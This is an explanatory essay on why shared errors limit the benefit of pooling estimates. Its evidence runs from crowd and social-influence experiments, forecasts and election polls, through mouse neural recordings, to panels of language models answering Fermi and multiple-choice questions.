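Other tasks also favour asking a second person instead of the same person again. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, people repeatedly judged pairs of unfamiliar faces, and pooling different people's decisions improved accuracy more than pooling one person's repeated decisions. *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom* tested asking people for a second estimate from someone else's perspective. Averaging the two estimates helped 93 of 150 participants in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another, but did not beat averaging two people's estimates.

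### What practice does to the shared error

Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, measured the floor in a more controlled task. They showed 63 people between 50 and 100 asterisks on a screen for two seconds and asked how many there were. Each person saw every number ten times, in different arrangements. For one person's repeated answers, and for crowds of up to ten people, they fitted the curve

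squared error = a/t + b

where t is the number of answers averaged and errors are fractions of the true number. The constant b is the floor. For crowds of different people, b corresponds to κ² and a to s².

In a second experiment, 62 new people first did 12 practice trials, learning the right answer after each estimate. The typical errors in the table are √(a + b) for one answer and √b for unlimited answers.

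| | a | b | Typical error, one answer | Typical error, unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no practice | 0.05 | 0.09 | 37% | 30% |
| Crowd, no practice | 0.10 | 0.045 | 38% | 21% |
| One person, after practice | 0.005 | 0.021 | 16% | 14% |
| Crowd, after practice | 0.024 | 0.003 | 16% | 5% |

Practice cut the term for people's individual errors to about a quarter of its size, and the floor, which averaging cannot remove, to about a fifteenth. Without practice, an unlimited crowd was as accurate as three independent people. With practice, it was as accurate as nine independent people who had also practiced. People mostly underestimate in such tasks, so feedback gives all of them the same correction. In the casino, the shared error changed direction from one container to the next, so practice with other containers might have helped much less.

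After practice, people gave almost the same answer every time, and Fiechter and Kornell found no benefit from averaging one person's answers. An expert who wants a better estimate is therefore better off asking another expert.

The two experiments used different people at different times and did not randomly assign who got the practice, but practice probably caused the fivefold fall in squared error. The floors are less certain because no crowd had more than ten members. The last column is therefore extrapolated from the fitted curve, and over ten answers a correlation that fades very slowly would look much the same as one that never fades. A flattening curve suggests a floor but does not show what the members share.

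### Mixing intuition with analysis

One way to find the cause is to vary what people may have in common and see whether the error floor changes. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* (Keck and Tang, 2020) did this by telling people how to think. In its largest study, 3,695 people each estimated the weight of a person in one of 40 photographs. Participants were randomly assigned to reason carefully with no time limit, answer from intuition within seconds, or answer without special instructions (the control group). Keck and Tang then drew random crowds from the answers to each photograph and averaged each crowd's estimates. The table gives the average error in pounds.

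| Crowd size | Control | Analytical | Intuitive | Half analytical, half intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 | 31.6 | 39.5 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 29.5 | 36.7 | 24.8 |
| 10 | 29.2 | 27.6 | 33.9 | 20.8 |
| 30 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 33.5 | 19.8 |

Increasing the control crowd from 10 people to 30 reduced its error by less than half a pound. The members' individual errors had already nearly cancelled, so almost all of the remaining 28.8 pounds was error that the group shared about each photograph. The mixed crowds looked at the same photographs, were no larger, and had a less accurate average member, yet their error was 9 pounds smaller. The way people think must therefore produce part of the shared error, and combining two ways of thinking cancels some of it.

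The improvement is surprisingly large. If the analytical and intuitive groups' shared errors were normally distributed and independent of each other, averaging them would leave an error of about 22 pounds. If the errors always went in the same direction, it would leave about 30. The mixed crowds' error was 19.8 pounds, as if nothing in a photograph, such as a loose coat, had misled both groups in the same direction. That alone would make the experiment worth repeating, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mixed crowds' advantage over purely analytical ones is also wide, from 1.2 to 13.6 pounds.

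Two smaller studies measured the error correlations themselves. In one, 152 people dated 40 historical events. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.18 if both were analytical, 0.07 if both were intuitive, and −0.03 if there was one of each. With these values, the formula for groups predicts that a mixed crowd of 48 would be off by about 51 years, and it was off by 52. For the control crowd, the formula predicts 78 years and the result was 79. It underestimates the error of the purely intuitive crowd, which was off by 82 years rather than the predicted 61, perhaps because a correlation doesn't reflect any tendency to date all the events too early or too late.

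In the other study, 98 people estimated the chances of each result in 48 football World Cup matches. Measured against bookmakers' odds, the errors of two judges in the same condition had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.90, compared with 0.41 for an intuitive and an analytical judge. The odds are themselves estimates, but mixed crowds also did better when Keck and Tang scored the forecasts against the match results.

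Keck and Tang did not measure which information each group used, and instructions and a time limit do not show how people reached their answers. They also expect the advantage to disappear in tasks such as formal logic, where intuitive answers may be so inaccurate that including them makes the pooled answer worse.

### Showing people one another's estimates

Keck and Tang's judges worked alone, but people often know what others think before they answer. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how this affects a crowd's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for being close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw the group's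 average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. Each group answered two questions under each condition, in random order.

Seeing other estimates made the students agree much more, but the group's error hardly changed. Their confidence still rose compared with that of students who did not see them. Lorenz and colleagues also counted how many of the 12 estimates were above the true value and how many were below it, and took the smaller number. This number is 6 when the truth lies in the middle of the estimates and 0 when it lies outside them all. Social influence lowered it by about one.

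The students' first answers, given before they saw anyone else's, already had a large shared error. The geometric mean was too low on all six questions, by 12 to 55 per cent. Social influence removed much of the students' individual error but left most of the shared error. An outsider would see 12 close estimates and take them as a sign of accuracy. The spread of independent estimates at least shows the size of people's individual errors, and social influence removes that information.

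The group's error fell slightly among students who saw the average, but mostly by accident. The experimenters showed the plain average, which a few huge estimates usually pushed far above the truth. Most estimates were too low, so students who moved towards the average also moved towards the truth.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more favourable result in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network (everyone has an equal voice), a centralised network (some people have far more influence than others) or a control group. They concluded that social influence in decentralised networks reliably improves the crowd's accuracy. This is possible when accurate members have more influence, for example because they change their minds less than others. As in DeGroot's model, discussion only reweights the first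 estimates, so it cannot remove an error that everyone shares equally. If the crowd improves, its members' errors must have differed, and the discussion must have given more weight to the better estimates.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile the conflicting findings. They reanalysed four experiments, including these two, with 2,885 people in 99 groups. Their model of a group's final estimate is

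ω × (one member's first estimate) + (1 − ω) × (average of all first estimates)

where ω measures how centralised the influence is. If the first estimates were roughly normal, more centralised influence made the group less accurate. If a few estimates were extremely high, it made the group more accurate.

The casino guesses show why. In 2013 the plain average was 74,936, while the true number was 12,564. If one random player had been given a third of the total weight, the result would have moved towards the truth whenever that player had guessed less than 74,936, as the great majority had. Influence of this kind makes up for a poor aggregation rule. Taking the geometric mean of the first guesses reduces the error much more, without any discussion.

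In the study by Almaatouq and colleagues, the shape of the first estimates depended on the question and was not assigned at random. Questions that produce extreme estimates may differ from the others in ways that also affect how people respond to one another.

### How many people correct for a shared source

In all these experiments, nobody told the participants where the other estimates came from. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, told their subjects exactly how the signals were generated. The subjects, mostly students in Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each drew an independent, unbiased signal. In one task the true number was 10 and the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0. Some subjects saw these four numbers, while the others saw A's 12 and three reports of 10.5, 11 and 6, each the average of A's signal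 and one of the other signals. This is like reading a news agency's story and three newspapers that each combine it with their own research.

The second set of numbers contains the same information as the first, because doubling a report and subtracting A's signal, 12, gives back the original signal. Both groups should therefore arrive at the same estimate, 7.75. Taking the four messages at face value gives 9.88, because it counts A's signal several times. The median answer was 8 among subjects who saw independent signals and 9.1 among those who saw the reports. In nine of the ten tasks, the groups' answers differed significantly in the direction of double counting. In the main version, subjects who saw the reports earned about €2.70 less than the others, which is almost half of what subjects earned for accuracy on average.

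Enke and Zimmermann gave each subject a score that is 0 for someone who removes the double counting completely and 1 for someone who takes every message at face value. The table gives the median score in several versions of the experiment.

| Version | Median score |
|---|---|
| Four independent signals | 0.05 |
| Shared source, four computers and three reports | 0.68 |
| The same, with three times the pay for accuracy | 0.65 |
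| Shared source, two computers and one report | 0.00 |
| Shared source, two computers and three reports | 0.25 |
| Subjects see both the shared-source and the independent version | 0.02 |

Most subjects could do the arithmetic, since they did it when there was only one report or when they had both versions to compare. Many who saw four messages did not notice that there was anything to subtract. Tripling the pay made subjects spend longer on the task but did not reduce the error.

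Enke and Zimmermann estimated how many subjects correct for the shared source by fitting a model with two types of people to data from the 94 who saw the reports under normal or triple pay. About 17 per cent were close to full correction, with a score of 0.06, and the other 83 per cent had an average score of 0.79. With three types, the share that corrects is 14 per cent. The standard error is about 5 percentage points. The share also depends on the design, since the median score was only 0.24 in a version that let subjects read the instructions at their own pace. In Hossain and Okui's *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (2019), subjects neglected correlation almost completely. They also gave too little weight to aggregated information about others' actions and too much to their own signals.

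Four messages are too few to show a permanent error, but taking many such messages at face value would produce one. If each signal has variance 1, the full correction leaves a variance of 0.25, and the face-value average leaves 0.44. With a hundred newspapers instead of three, the corrected estimate would have a variance of 0.01, but the face-value average would have 0.26, because about half of the agency's error would remain in it. The typical error would be about five times as large with the face-value average. Readers could avoid this excess error, because the messages contain the information needed to correct it.

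Trading in a market did not eliminate individual mistakes when Enke and Zimmermann let subjects trade an asset after seeing the same kinds of messages. Those who saw the shared source had a median score of 0.69, and prices moved in the direction of the double-counted signal. Subjects were told the true value and their profits after each round, but they learned little. In the market of Lou and colleagues, the price reflects all the information because every trader understands the correlations, which few of Enke and Zimmermann's traders did.

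Mudekereza (2025), in *Aggregate Efficiency in Games*, argues that such biases should seldom matter in a large population. He studies people who choose an action after seeing a sample of what others do, and proves that, as samples grow, the patterns of correlation that distort overall behaviour become vanishingly rare among all possible patterns. These patterns can still be common in practice, as when one press agency supplies every newspaper. Mudekereza notes that platforms, networks of like-minded friends and firms can create them, sometimes because they profit from them.

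### Forecasters and pollsters

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns people to sources, so researchers have to infer the shared error from the errors people make. Economic forecasters' errors are strongly correlated, at about 0.8 for growth in the survey that Diebold and colleagues used. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined forecasts of US national product from four major econometric models, using some rules that allow for dependence between the models' errors and others that ignore it. The simple average was among the best. If the errors of four such models had a correlation of 0.8, their average would be only as accurate as that of 1.2 independent models, so no averaging rule would have had much room to improve on a single forecast.

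According to *Has macro forecasting failed*, the largest errors came at turning points of the business cycle and in recessions. Forecasters greatly overestimated growth in 1982, when a severe downturn cut short a weak recovery. They underestimated it in 1980, when a recession turned out milder than expected, and in the strong years of 1983, 1984 and 1988. A steady bias towards optimism or pessimism would not produce this pattern.

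Perhaps the available data gave no warning of the 1982 downturn, so pooling the forecasts could not have revealed it. Or perhaps the data did contain a warning, but every forecaster missed it because they all used similar theories. Past errors look the same in both cases. An experiment like Keck and Tang's could help to distinguish them by adding forecasters who work in a very different way and checking whether the average improves.

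Election polls are better suited to measuring a shared error, because many pollsters ask about the same election and the actual result is later known. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 US state-level campaigns with the results. The typical error of a poll was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the reported margins of error imply. Those margins cover only the random error from sampling respondents.

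Polls of the same election share an error, and each election supplies one draw of it. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that this shared error averaged about 2 percentage points in one direction or the other. If it is normally distributed, it accounts for about half of a poll's mean squared error, so the average of even an unlimited number of polls of one election would be only about as accurate as the average of two polls with independent errors. They suggest that the shared error arises because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote, but their data cannot confirm either explanation.

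Polls for the 2024 US presidential election had an error of this kind. Leading averages of the final national polls put Kamala Harris about one point ahead, but Donald Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points. Twenty independent polls of 1,000 people each would have a standard error of 0.7 points on that margin, so a miss of 2.5 points is too large to be sampling error. National polling averages had also understated Trump's margin in 2016 and 2020. If the error is stable, pollsters can estimate its size from past results and subtract it. But three misses in the same direction are weak evidence that it is stable, because they would happen one time in four even if the direction were random.

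## Recordings from large populations of neurons

Pollsters get only one draw of their shared error per election, but neuroscientists can show an animal the same picture a thousand times and get a thousand draws, and they always know what the picture was. A neuron in the visual part of the brain responds more strongly to some pictures than to others, but its response to the same picture varies between showings. Each neuron is a noisy signal, and the state is some feature of the picture, such as the angle of a pattern of stripes. Microscopes can now record thousands of neurons at once, so researchers can ask whether the information about the state levels off as they use more of them.

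Researchers became interested in this question because a single neuron can often distinguish two similar stimuli about as well as a trained observer, even though the observer has a great many neurons to draw on. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons while repeating a stimulus, and found that the noise in the two had an average correlation of 0.12. They concluded that even this weak a correlation could greatly reduce the benefit of pooling. If all neurons responded to the stimulus in the same way and every pair had this correlation, the limit of 1/ρ would apply, and pooling any number of neurons would be no more precise than pooling about eight independent ones.

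### Linear Fisher information

Real neurons respond in different ways. Suppose that turning the stripes by one degree changes the average response of neuron i by aᵢ, which is positive for some neurons and negative for others. A reader estimates the angle from a weighted sum of the responses, and the estimate is unbiased for small turns if the weights satisfy Σwᵢaᵢ = 1. Let Σ, without a subscript, again be the table of noise covariances, and let a be the column of the aᵢ. The best weights then give the estimate a precision of

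I = aᵀΣ⁻¹a

Neuroscientists call this precision the *linear Fisher information*. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018) lists it among several closely related measures of how accurately a reader can estimate the stimulus. The typical error is 1/√I, where I is the information. If every aᵢ is 1, the formula is the same as for guests who all try to report the number of beans. If the noise is independent, the information grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

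When the aᵢ differ, strong correlations can be harmless. If half of the neurons respond more as the stripes turn clockwise and the other half respond less, subtracting one half's responses from the other's, as with groups A and B, removes any noise that raises every response together. A neuron that does not respond to the angle can also help if it shares noise with neurons that do, just as reading the empty scale helped the visitors to the workshop.

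### Noise that mimics a change in the stimulus

Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014) argued in *Information-limiting correlations* that only one kind of correlation limits the information. In this kind, which they call *differential correlation*, the shared noise gives neurons i and j a covariance proportional to aᵢaⱼ, meaning that the loadings of the shared error are proportional to the neurons' responses to the state. On each showing, the noise changes all the responses exactly as a small turn of the stripes would.

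Let c be the size of this apparent turn and ε its variance. (This ε has no subscript and plays the part of κ² in the earlier sections.) Any weights that report a real turn correctly also report c in full. If the rest of the noise would allow information I₀, the best estimate has variance 1/I₀ + ε, so

I = I₀/(1 + εI₀)

However large I₀ becomes, the information never exceeds 1/ε.

For example, suppose that the neurons' own noise is independent and that each neuron alone estimates the angle with a typical error of 10 degrees, so its information is 0.01. If the apparent turn is typically half a degree, ε is 0.25 and the limit on the information is 4.

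| Neurons | I₀ | Information | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.12° |
| 400 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.71° |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.86 | 0.59° |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.85 | 0.51° |
| No limit | No limit | 4 | 0.50° |

The correlation that causes this limit is very small. Each neuron's own noise is ten times as large as its response to a one-degree turn, so the shared noise gives two neurons a correlation of only 0.0025 in size, about a fiftieth of what Zohary and colleagues measured. With 500 presentations of a stimulus, the typical error in measuring a pair's correlation is about 0.045, 18 times as large as this shared-noise correlation. Moreno-Bote and colleagues warned that other, harmless correlations would probably hide the differential ones. They proposed looking for the effect on the information instead, using fairly simple decoders (rules that estimate the stimulus from the responses).

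There is good reason to expect some noise of this kind because, as Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues point out, the neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, get their input from a smaller population of neurons. Noise in that input reaches the cortex in the same form as the signal, so adding more cortical neurons cannot average it away. Measurements are needed to find out how large ε is and whether the cortex has enough neurons to come near the limit.

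### What the recordings found

The large recordings come from mice whose neurons contain a protein that glows when the cell is active. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. In 16 sessions, four mice watched stripes drift in one of eight directions. Information about the direction grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When they shuffled each neuron's trials separately, which removes the correlations but keeps every neuron's own responses, the information grew in proportion to the number of neurons.

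To look for a limit, they plotted 1/I against 1/N, where N is the number of neurons. If I₀ is proportional to N, the plot is a straight line that meets 1/N = 0 at a height of one divided by the limit. The line fitted almost perfectly, and the height was above zero in every session. Extended to larger populations, the fit implied that tens of thousands of neurons hold 95 per cent of the information. Estimates for the whole area range from 283,000 to 655,500 neurons, so the mouse would have many more than it needs.

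Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, recorded 1,031 to 2,191 neurons in each of five mice, which watched stripes tilted 30 degrees to one side or the other. Information about the tilt stopped increasing at about 1,000 neurons. The largest mode of shared noise was about ten times as strong as any other, but it did little harm because it lay almost at right angles to the signal. Weaker modes that lined up with the signal set the limit. Hazon, Minces and colleagues (2022), in *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity*, reported a similar limit in the hippocampus, an area whose neurons indicate where the animal is. The error in estimating a mouse's position stopped falling at about 10 centimetres, with between 300 and 1,400 neurons.

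In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) made much larger recordings, of up to 50,000 neurons, and could use the neurons' activity to tell apart stripes whose angles differed by only 0.35 degrees. Rumyantsev and colleagues had estimated from a second set of mice that the cortex could just distinguish stripes 4.8 degrees apart. The two studies used different stimuli and defined the threshold differently, but a roughly tenfold gap in precision means about a hundredfold gap in information. That is hard to reconcile with a plateau at 1,000 neurons. Marius Pachitariu, a member of the Stringer team, suggested in an article by Janelia, his research institute, that the earlier studies had recorded too few neurons.

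The studies also disagree about why mice see as poorly as they do. Stringer and colleagues found that the neural threshold was almost 100 times finer than the behavioural one, and concluded that the rest of the brain fails to extract the information in the visual cortex. Rumyantsev and colleagues found that their limit was close to the animals' visual acuity, but thought the agreement was probably a coincidence. Kafashan and colleagues list behavioural thresholds from 6.6 to about 40 degrees in different experiments, so a match with behaviour is weak evidence for any particular limit.

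Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reanalyzed some of the Stringer team's recordings. The recordings cover 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice that watched stripes at angles between 43 and 47 degrees, with about 1,000 trials per degree. The Stringer team had fitted the decoder's performance with a curve that has a finite limit. Moosavi and colleagues concluded from the same data that the information has no limit and grows roughly as the square root of the number of neurons.

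| Study | Neurons recorded at once | What the animals saw or did | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafashan and colleagues | 273–386 | Stripes drifting in eight directions | Limit, 95% of it reached with tens of thousands |
| Rumyantsev and colleagues | 1,031–2,191 | Stripes at +30° or −30° | Plateau at about 1,000 |
| Hazon and colleagues | Position error bottoms out at 300–1,400 | Moved around freely | Limit of about 10 cm |
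| Stringer and colleagues | Up to 50,000 | Stripes at many angles | Threshold of 0.35° |
| Moosavi and colleagues | 17,631–21,469 | Stripes at 43° to 47° | No limit, growth near N^0.5 |

### Why the extrapolations disagree

The noise in N neurons is a mixture of N independent patterns of joint activity, called *modes*. In one mode, for instance, all the neurons might become more active together. Mathematicians call the modes the eigenvectors of the covariance table, and their variances its eigenvalues. Each mode works like an independent signal, so the precisions add up:

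I = A × (q₁/λ₁ + q₂/λ₂ + … + q_N/λ_N)

Here A is the sum of the aᵢ², λₖ is the variance of mode k, and qₖ is the share of the signal that lies along that mode. The shares add up to 1.

In random samples of neurons, A grows in proportion to N. A mode that keeps a fixed share of the signal can therefore limit the information only if its variance also grows in proportion to N. It cannot grow faster, because the total variance is proportional to N. Moosavi and colleagues prove that the information has a limit only if modes whose variance grows this way take up the whole signal as N increases, and the share left for the other modes shrinks fast enough. If the number of growing modes is unlimited, their contributions must also add up to a finite total. Moosavi and colleagues also prove that when the information in random samples from a fixed population rises towards a limit, the noise must contain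 differential correlations. Moreno-Bote and colleagues had shown this only for particular kinds of covariance.

The condition is hard to check in a small sample. In the example with a limit of 4, the whole signal lies along one growing mode. If 1 per cent of it lay instead along modes whose variance doesn't grow, the information from 1,000 neurons would be 2.93 instead of 2.86, a difference that no experiment of that size would detect. With 100,000 neurons it would be 13.9 instead of 4.0, and it would keep growing without limit. A straight line like Kafashan and colleagues' would fit either case almost perfectly over 300 neurons. Moosavi and colleagues point out more generally that a good fit of I₀/(1 + εI₀) can't establish a limit, because I₀ need not grow in proportion to N.

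Their alternative is to measure how the modes themselves change with sample size. In the mice, the variance of the kth largest mode was roughly proportional to N/k^(1+α), and the share of the signal along a mode was proportional to its variance raised to a power γ. Putting these into the formula for I makes the contribution of mode k proportional to

1/k^((1+α)(γ−1))

The sum of these terms stays finite only if the exponent is above 1, which requires γ to be above (2 + α)/(1 + α). In the mouse described in most detail, α was 0.164, so γ had to be above 1.859, but it was only 1.415. The exponent is then 0.483, and the sum over N modes grows as N^0.517. Halving the typical error therefore takes about 15 times as many neurons, close to the number for the slowly fading correlation with β = 0.5. The other four mice gave similar results.

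The formula also suggests why some methods find a plateau whether or not one exists. If an analyst keeps only a fixed number of the largest modes, the sum has a fixed number of terms and can't grow for ever. Rumyantsev and colleagues had fewer trials than neurons, so they reduced the activity to the five dimensions in which the two stimuli were easiest to tell apart, which were not simply the five largest noise modes. They found that further dimensions only added noise. But when Moosavi and colleagues applied this method to simulated neurons whose information had no limit, it still produced a plateau. Rumyantsev and colleagues had confirmed their result with other decoders, but these used regularisation, which gives less weight to the weaker modes and can also produce a false plateau.

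In Kafashan and colleagues' data, the noisiest dimensions, which together held 90 per cent of the variance, contained only 59 per cent of the information, so the less noisy dimensions contributed substantially.

Moosavi and colleagues also extrapolate, because they estimated γ from groups of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons and their growth curve depends on the fitted power laws well before it reaches the 20,000 recorded cells. The limited number of trials distorts estimates of the small modes. Correcting for this changed the average α to 0.10 and γ to 1.26. That is still below the critical value in every mouse, but it implies growth of about N^0.7 rather than N^0.5, so the conclusion that there is no limit is more certain than the growth rate. Calcium imaging also adds noise to each cell's signal. Kafashan and colleagues argue that the slower imaging in the largest recordings adds more of it, which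 would make the information appear to level off later than it really does.

The eye supplies a finite amount of information, so "without bound" can describe only the pattern of noise in the cortex. No recording can rule out a limit far above the amount of information measured. The practical question is whether the information levels off before all the neurons in the visual cortex are included. If the N^0.517 curve holds, the whole area contains about four to six times as much information as 20,000 of its neurons.

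### A recording that could settle it

The power laws and the saturating formula predict very different increases in information between 20,000 and 100,000 neurons. Under the power laws, information would rise by a factor of between 2.3 and 3.2, depending on whether one uses the raw or the corrected exponents. Under the saturating formula, it would rise by only about 10 per cent if it reaches 95 per cent of its limit at 48,000 neurons, a cautious figure from Kafashan and colleagues. With the limit that Rumyantsev and colleagues fitted, it would rise by 2 per cent.

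Testing whether information stops growing as neurons are added requires many trials as well as many neurons. According to Kafashan and colleagues, estimating the noise correlations precisely takes about as many showings of the same stimulus as there are neurons. For 100,000 neurons, that would take about 39 hours at one showing every 1.4 seconds, the pace in the recordings Moosavi and colleagues used. Training a decoder directly on the responses avoids estimating the correlations, but the decoder can have its own biases. Even after a successful test at 100,000 neurons, researchers would have to extrapolate to the rest of the brain area. Kafashan and colleagues write that only a recording of every neuron that encodes the stimulus could rule out further growth, and they do not expect such a recording from a mammal in the foreseeable future.

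## Panels of language models

A language model is a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It usually picks each fragment partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers therefore often ask one model the same question many times, or ask several models, and combine the answers. An early test on a set of school mathematics problems encouraged this practice. With one answer per problem, Google's PaLM was right 56.5 per cent of the time, and the most common of 40 answers was right 74.4 per cent of the time, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

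Panels of language models also allow a direct test of pooling, because researchers can easily collect many answers and score them against a known truth. A model's earlier answers don't affect its later ones unless someone includes them in the prompt, but all its answers to a question can share an error that averaging won't remove.

### Thirty estimates from one model

Carolina Fortuna and Blaž Bertalanič ran this test in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. The answers came from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too large had an error of 1.

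They split each error into the model's average error over all questions, an error c shared by all its answers to the same question, and a remainder. In the median model, c accounted for 90.6 per cent of the variance across questions. The remainders of two answers to the same question were almost uncorrelated. By the formula for the effective number of sources, thirty answers were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to hardly more.

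The table shows how much several procedures reduced the error of a single answer in the median model. The score is the average absolute error, with each error capped at five orders of magnitude.

| Procedure | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Average 30 answers | 1.7% |
| Let five copies of the model answer, then revise twice after seeing one another's answers | 2.1% |
| Average 30 answers, then recalibrate using questions with known answers | 4.3% |
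| Average 30 answers that are unbiased on each question (simulation) | 74–79% |

In the simulation, Fortuna and Bertalanič kept the size of every error but chose its direction at random. The gap between 1.7 and 74 per cent therefore arises because answers to the same question tend to err in the same direction.

Debate brought the answers closer together but did not improve them much, as with the students in Zurich. The typical spread among five answers fell by 93 per cent, while the variance of the shared error fell by 0.9 per cent. Models that revised their own answers without seeing any others improved about as much. A software fault sometimes showed a model a misread version of another's answer, but leaving out the affected teams did not change these results.

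A panel that mixed five similarly accurate models had 6.6 per cent less error than the average of five panels each drawn from just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a panel drawn only from the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. The errors of two different models still had a correlation of 0.59, and the weaker models' larger errors outweighed the benefit of diversity.

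Recalibration works like the host's correction from opened jars. It removed the model's average error over all questions but left the variance of c almost unchanged. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this shared pattern explained only 17 per cent of c's variance in the median model. The rest could come from similar training text or from the questions themselves. An audit found only 5.5 per cent of the reference answers suspect, so wrong reference answers are not the main source.

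Eleven of the 15 models have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest has about 72 billion. The models ran with reasoning modes off and had to answer before giving reasons. Results could differ for larger models or for models that reason at length before answering.

The models also differed in how much averaging helped them estimate the number of objects in a container, as in jelly-bean contests. Averaging thirty answers cut gpt-oss-20b's error by 21.7 per cent and the median model's by 2.1 per cent. There were only 15 such questions.

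### When a vote settles on the wrong answer

When a question has one right answer, a panel can choose the most common response. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* with 13 models of up to about 20 billion parameters. As a model answers a question more times, the vote settles on the answer that the model is most likely to give. Voting therefore removes occasional errors if that answer is right, but removes occasional correct answers if it is wrong.

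On school mathematics, a single answer was right 34.3 per cent of the time, and at least one of thirty answers was right on 54.4 per cent of the problems. Voting was barely more accurate than a single answer. Here the answers contained information that the vote missed, because the right number in such a problem is rarely a lucky guess, and someone who could check each answer would find it.

Accuracy rose to 61.9 per cent when five copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. The gain was 26.5 points with one other copy and 26.6 points with 29, so adding more copies made almost no difference. Fortuna and Bertalanič think much of the gain came from the chance to reason before answering again.

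*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares majority voting with a single attempt on 198 hard science questions. Voting was less likely to give the right answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for one family of small models and on 65.7 per cent for another. The overall score need not fall, because voting can help on the remaining questions.

Reasoning before answering has two opposite effects on voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, taking eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were typically 13 percentage points more likely to match, but the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent. Across eight models, voting removed about a quarter of the errors on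 competition mathematics, whether or not the models reasoned first, which is far more than averaging removed on the Fermi problems.

### Panels of different models

Using models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. Part of this agreement must come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, but an option that tempts every model still produces a shared error.

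Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with about 75 per cent for the average model and 90.5 per cent for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

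At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the panel collectively has the answer, but the figure does not support that, because if fifteen people each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

The vote gave Gemini 3.1 Pro no more weight than the weakest model, which was right on 57.7 per cent of the questions. This may explain part of the vote's shortfall. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), a rule trained on questions with known answers used features such as the similarity between answers and the models' confidence. It was right 60.3 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent for the best model and 52.2 per cent for a majority vote.

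Better voting rules helped much less in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have reached about 94 per cent. Established rules for weighting the votes closed such gaps by at most 11 per cent, even with access to the right answers. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the errors may be defensible readings.

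An analyst can try to choose models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for such differences without using any test answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than apart. They then subtracted what the length and mix of characters alone would predict. Pairs whose responses still differed more after this adjustment tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, though the correlation was modest, at about −0.2.

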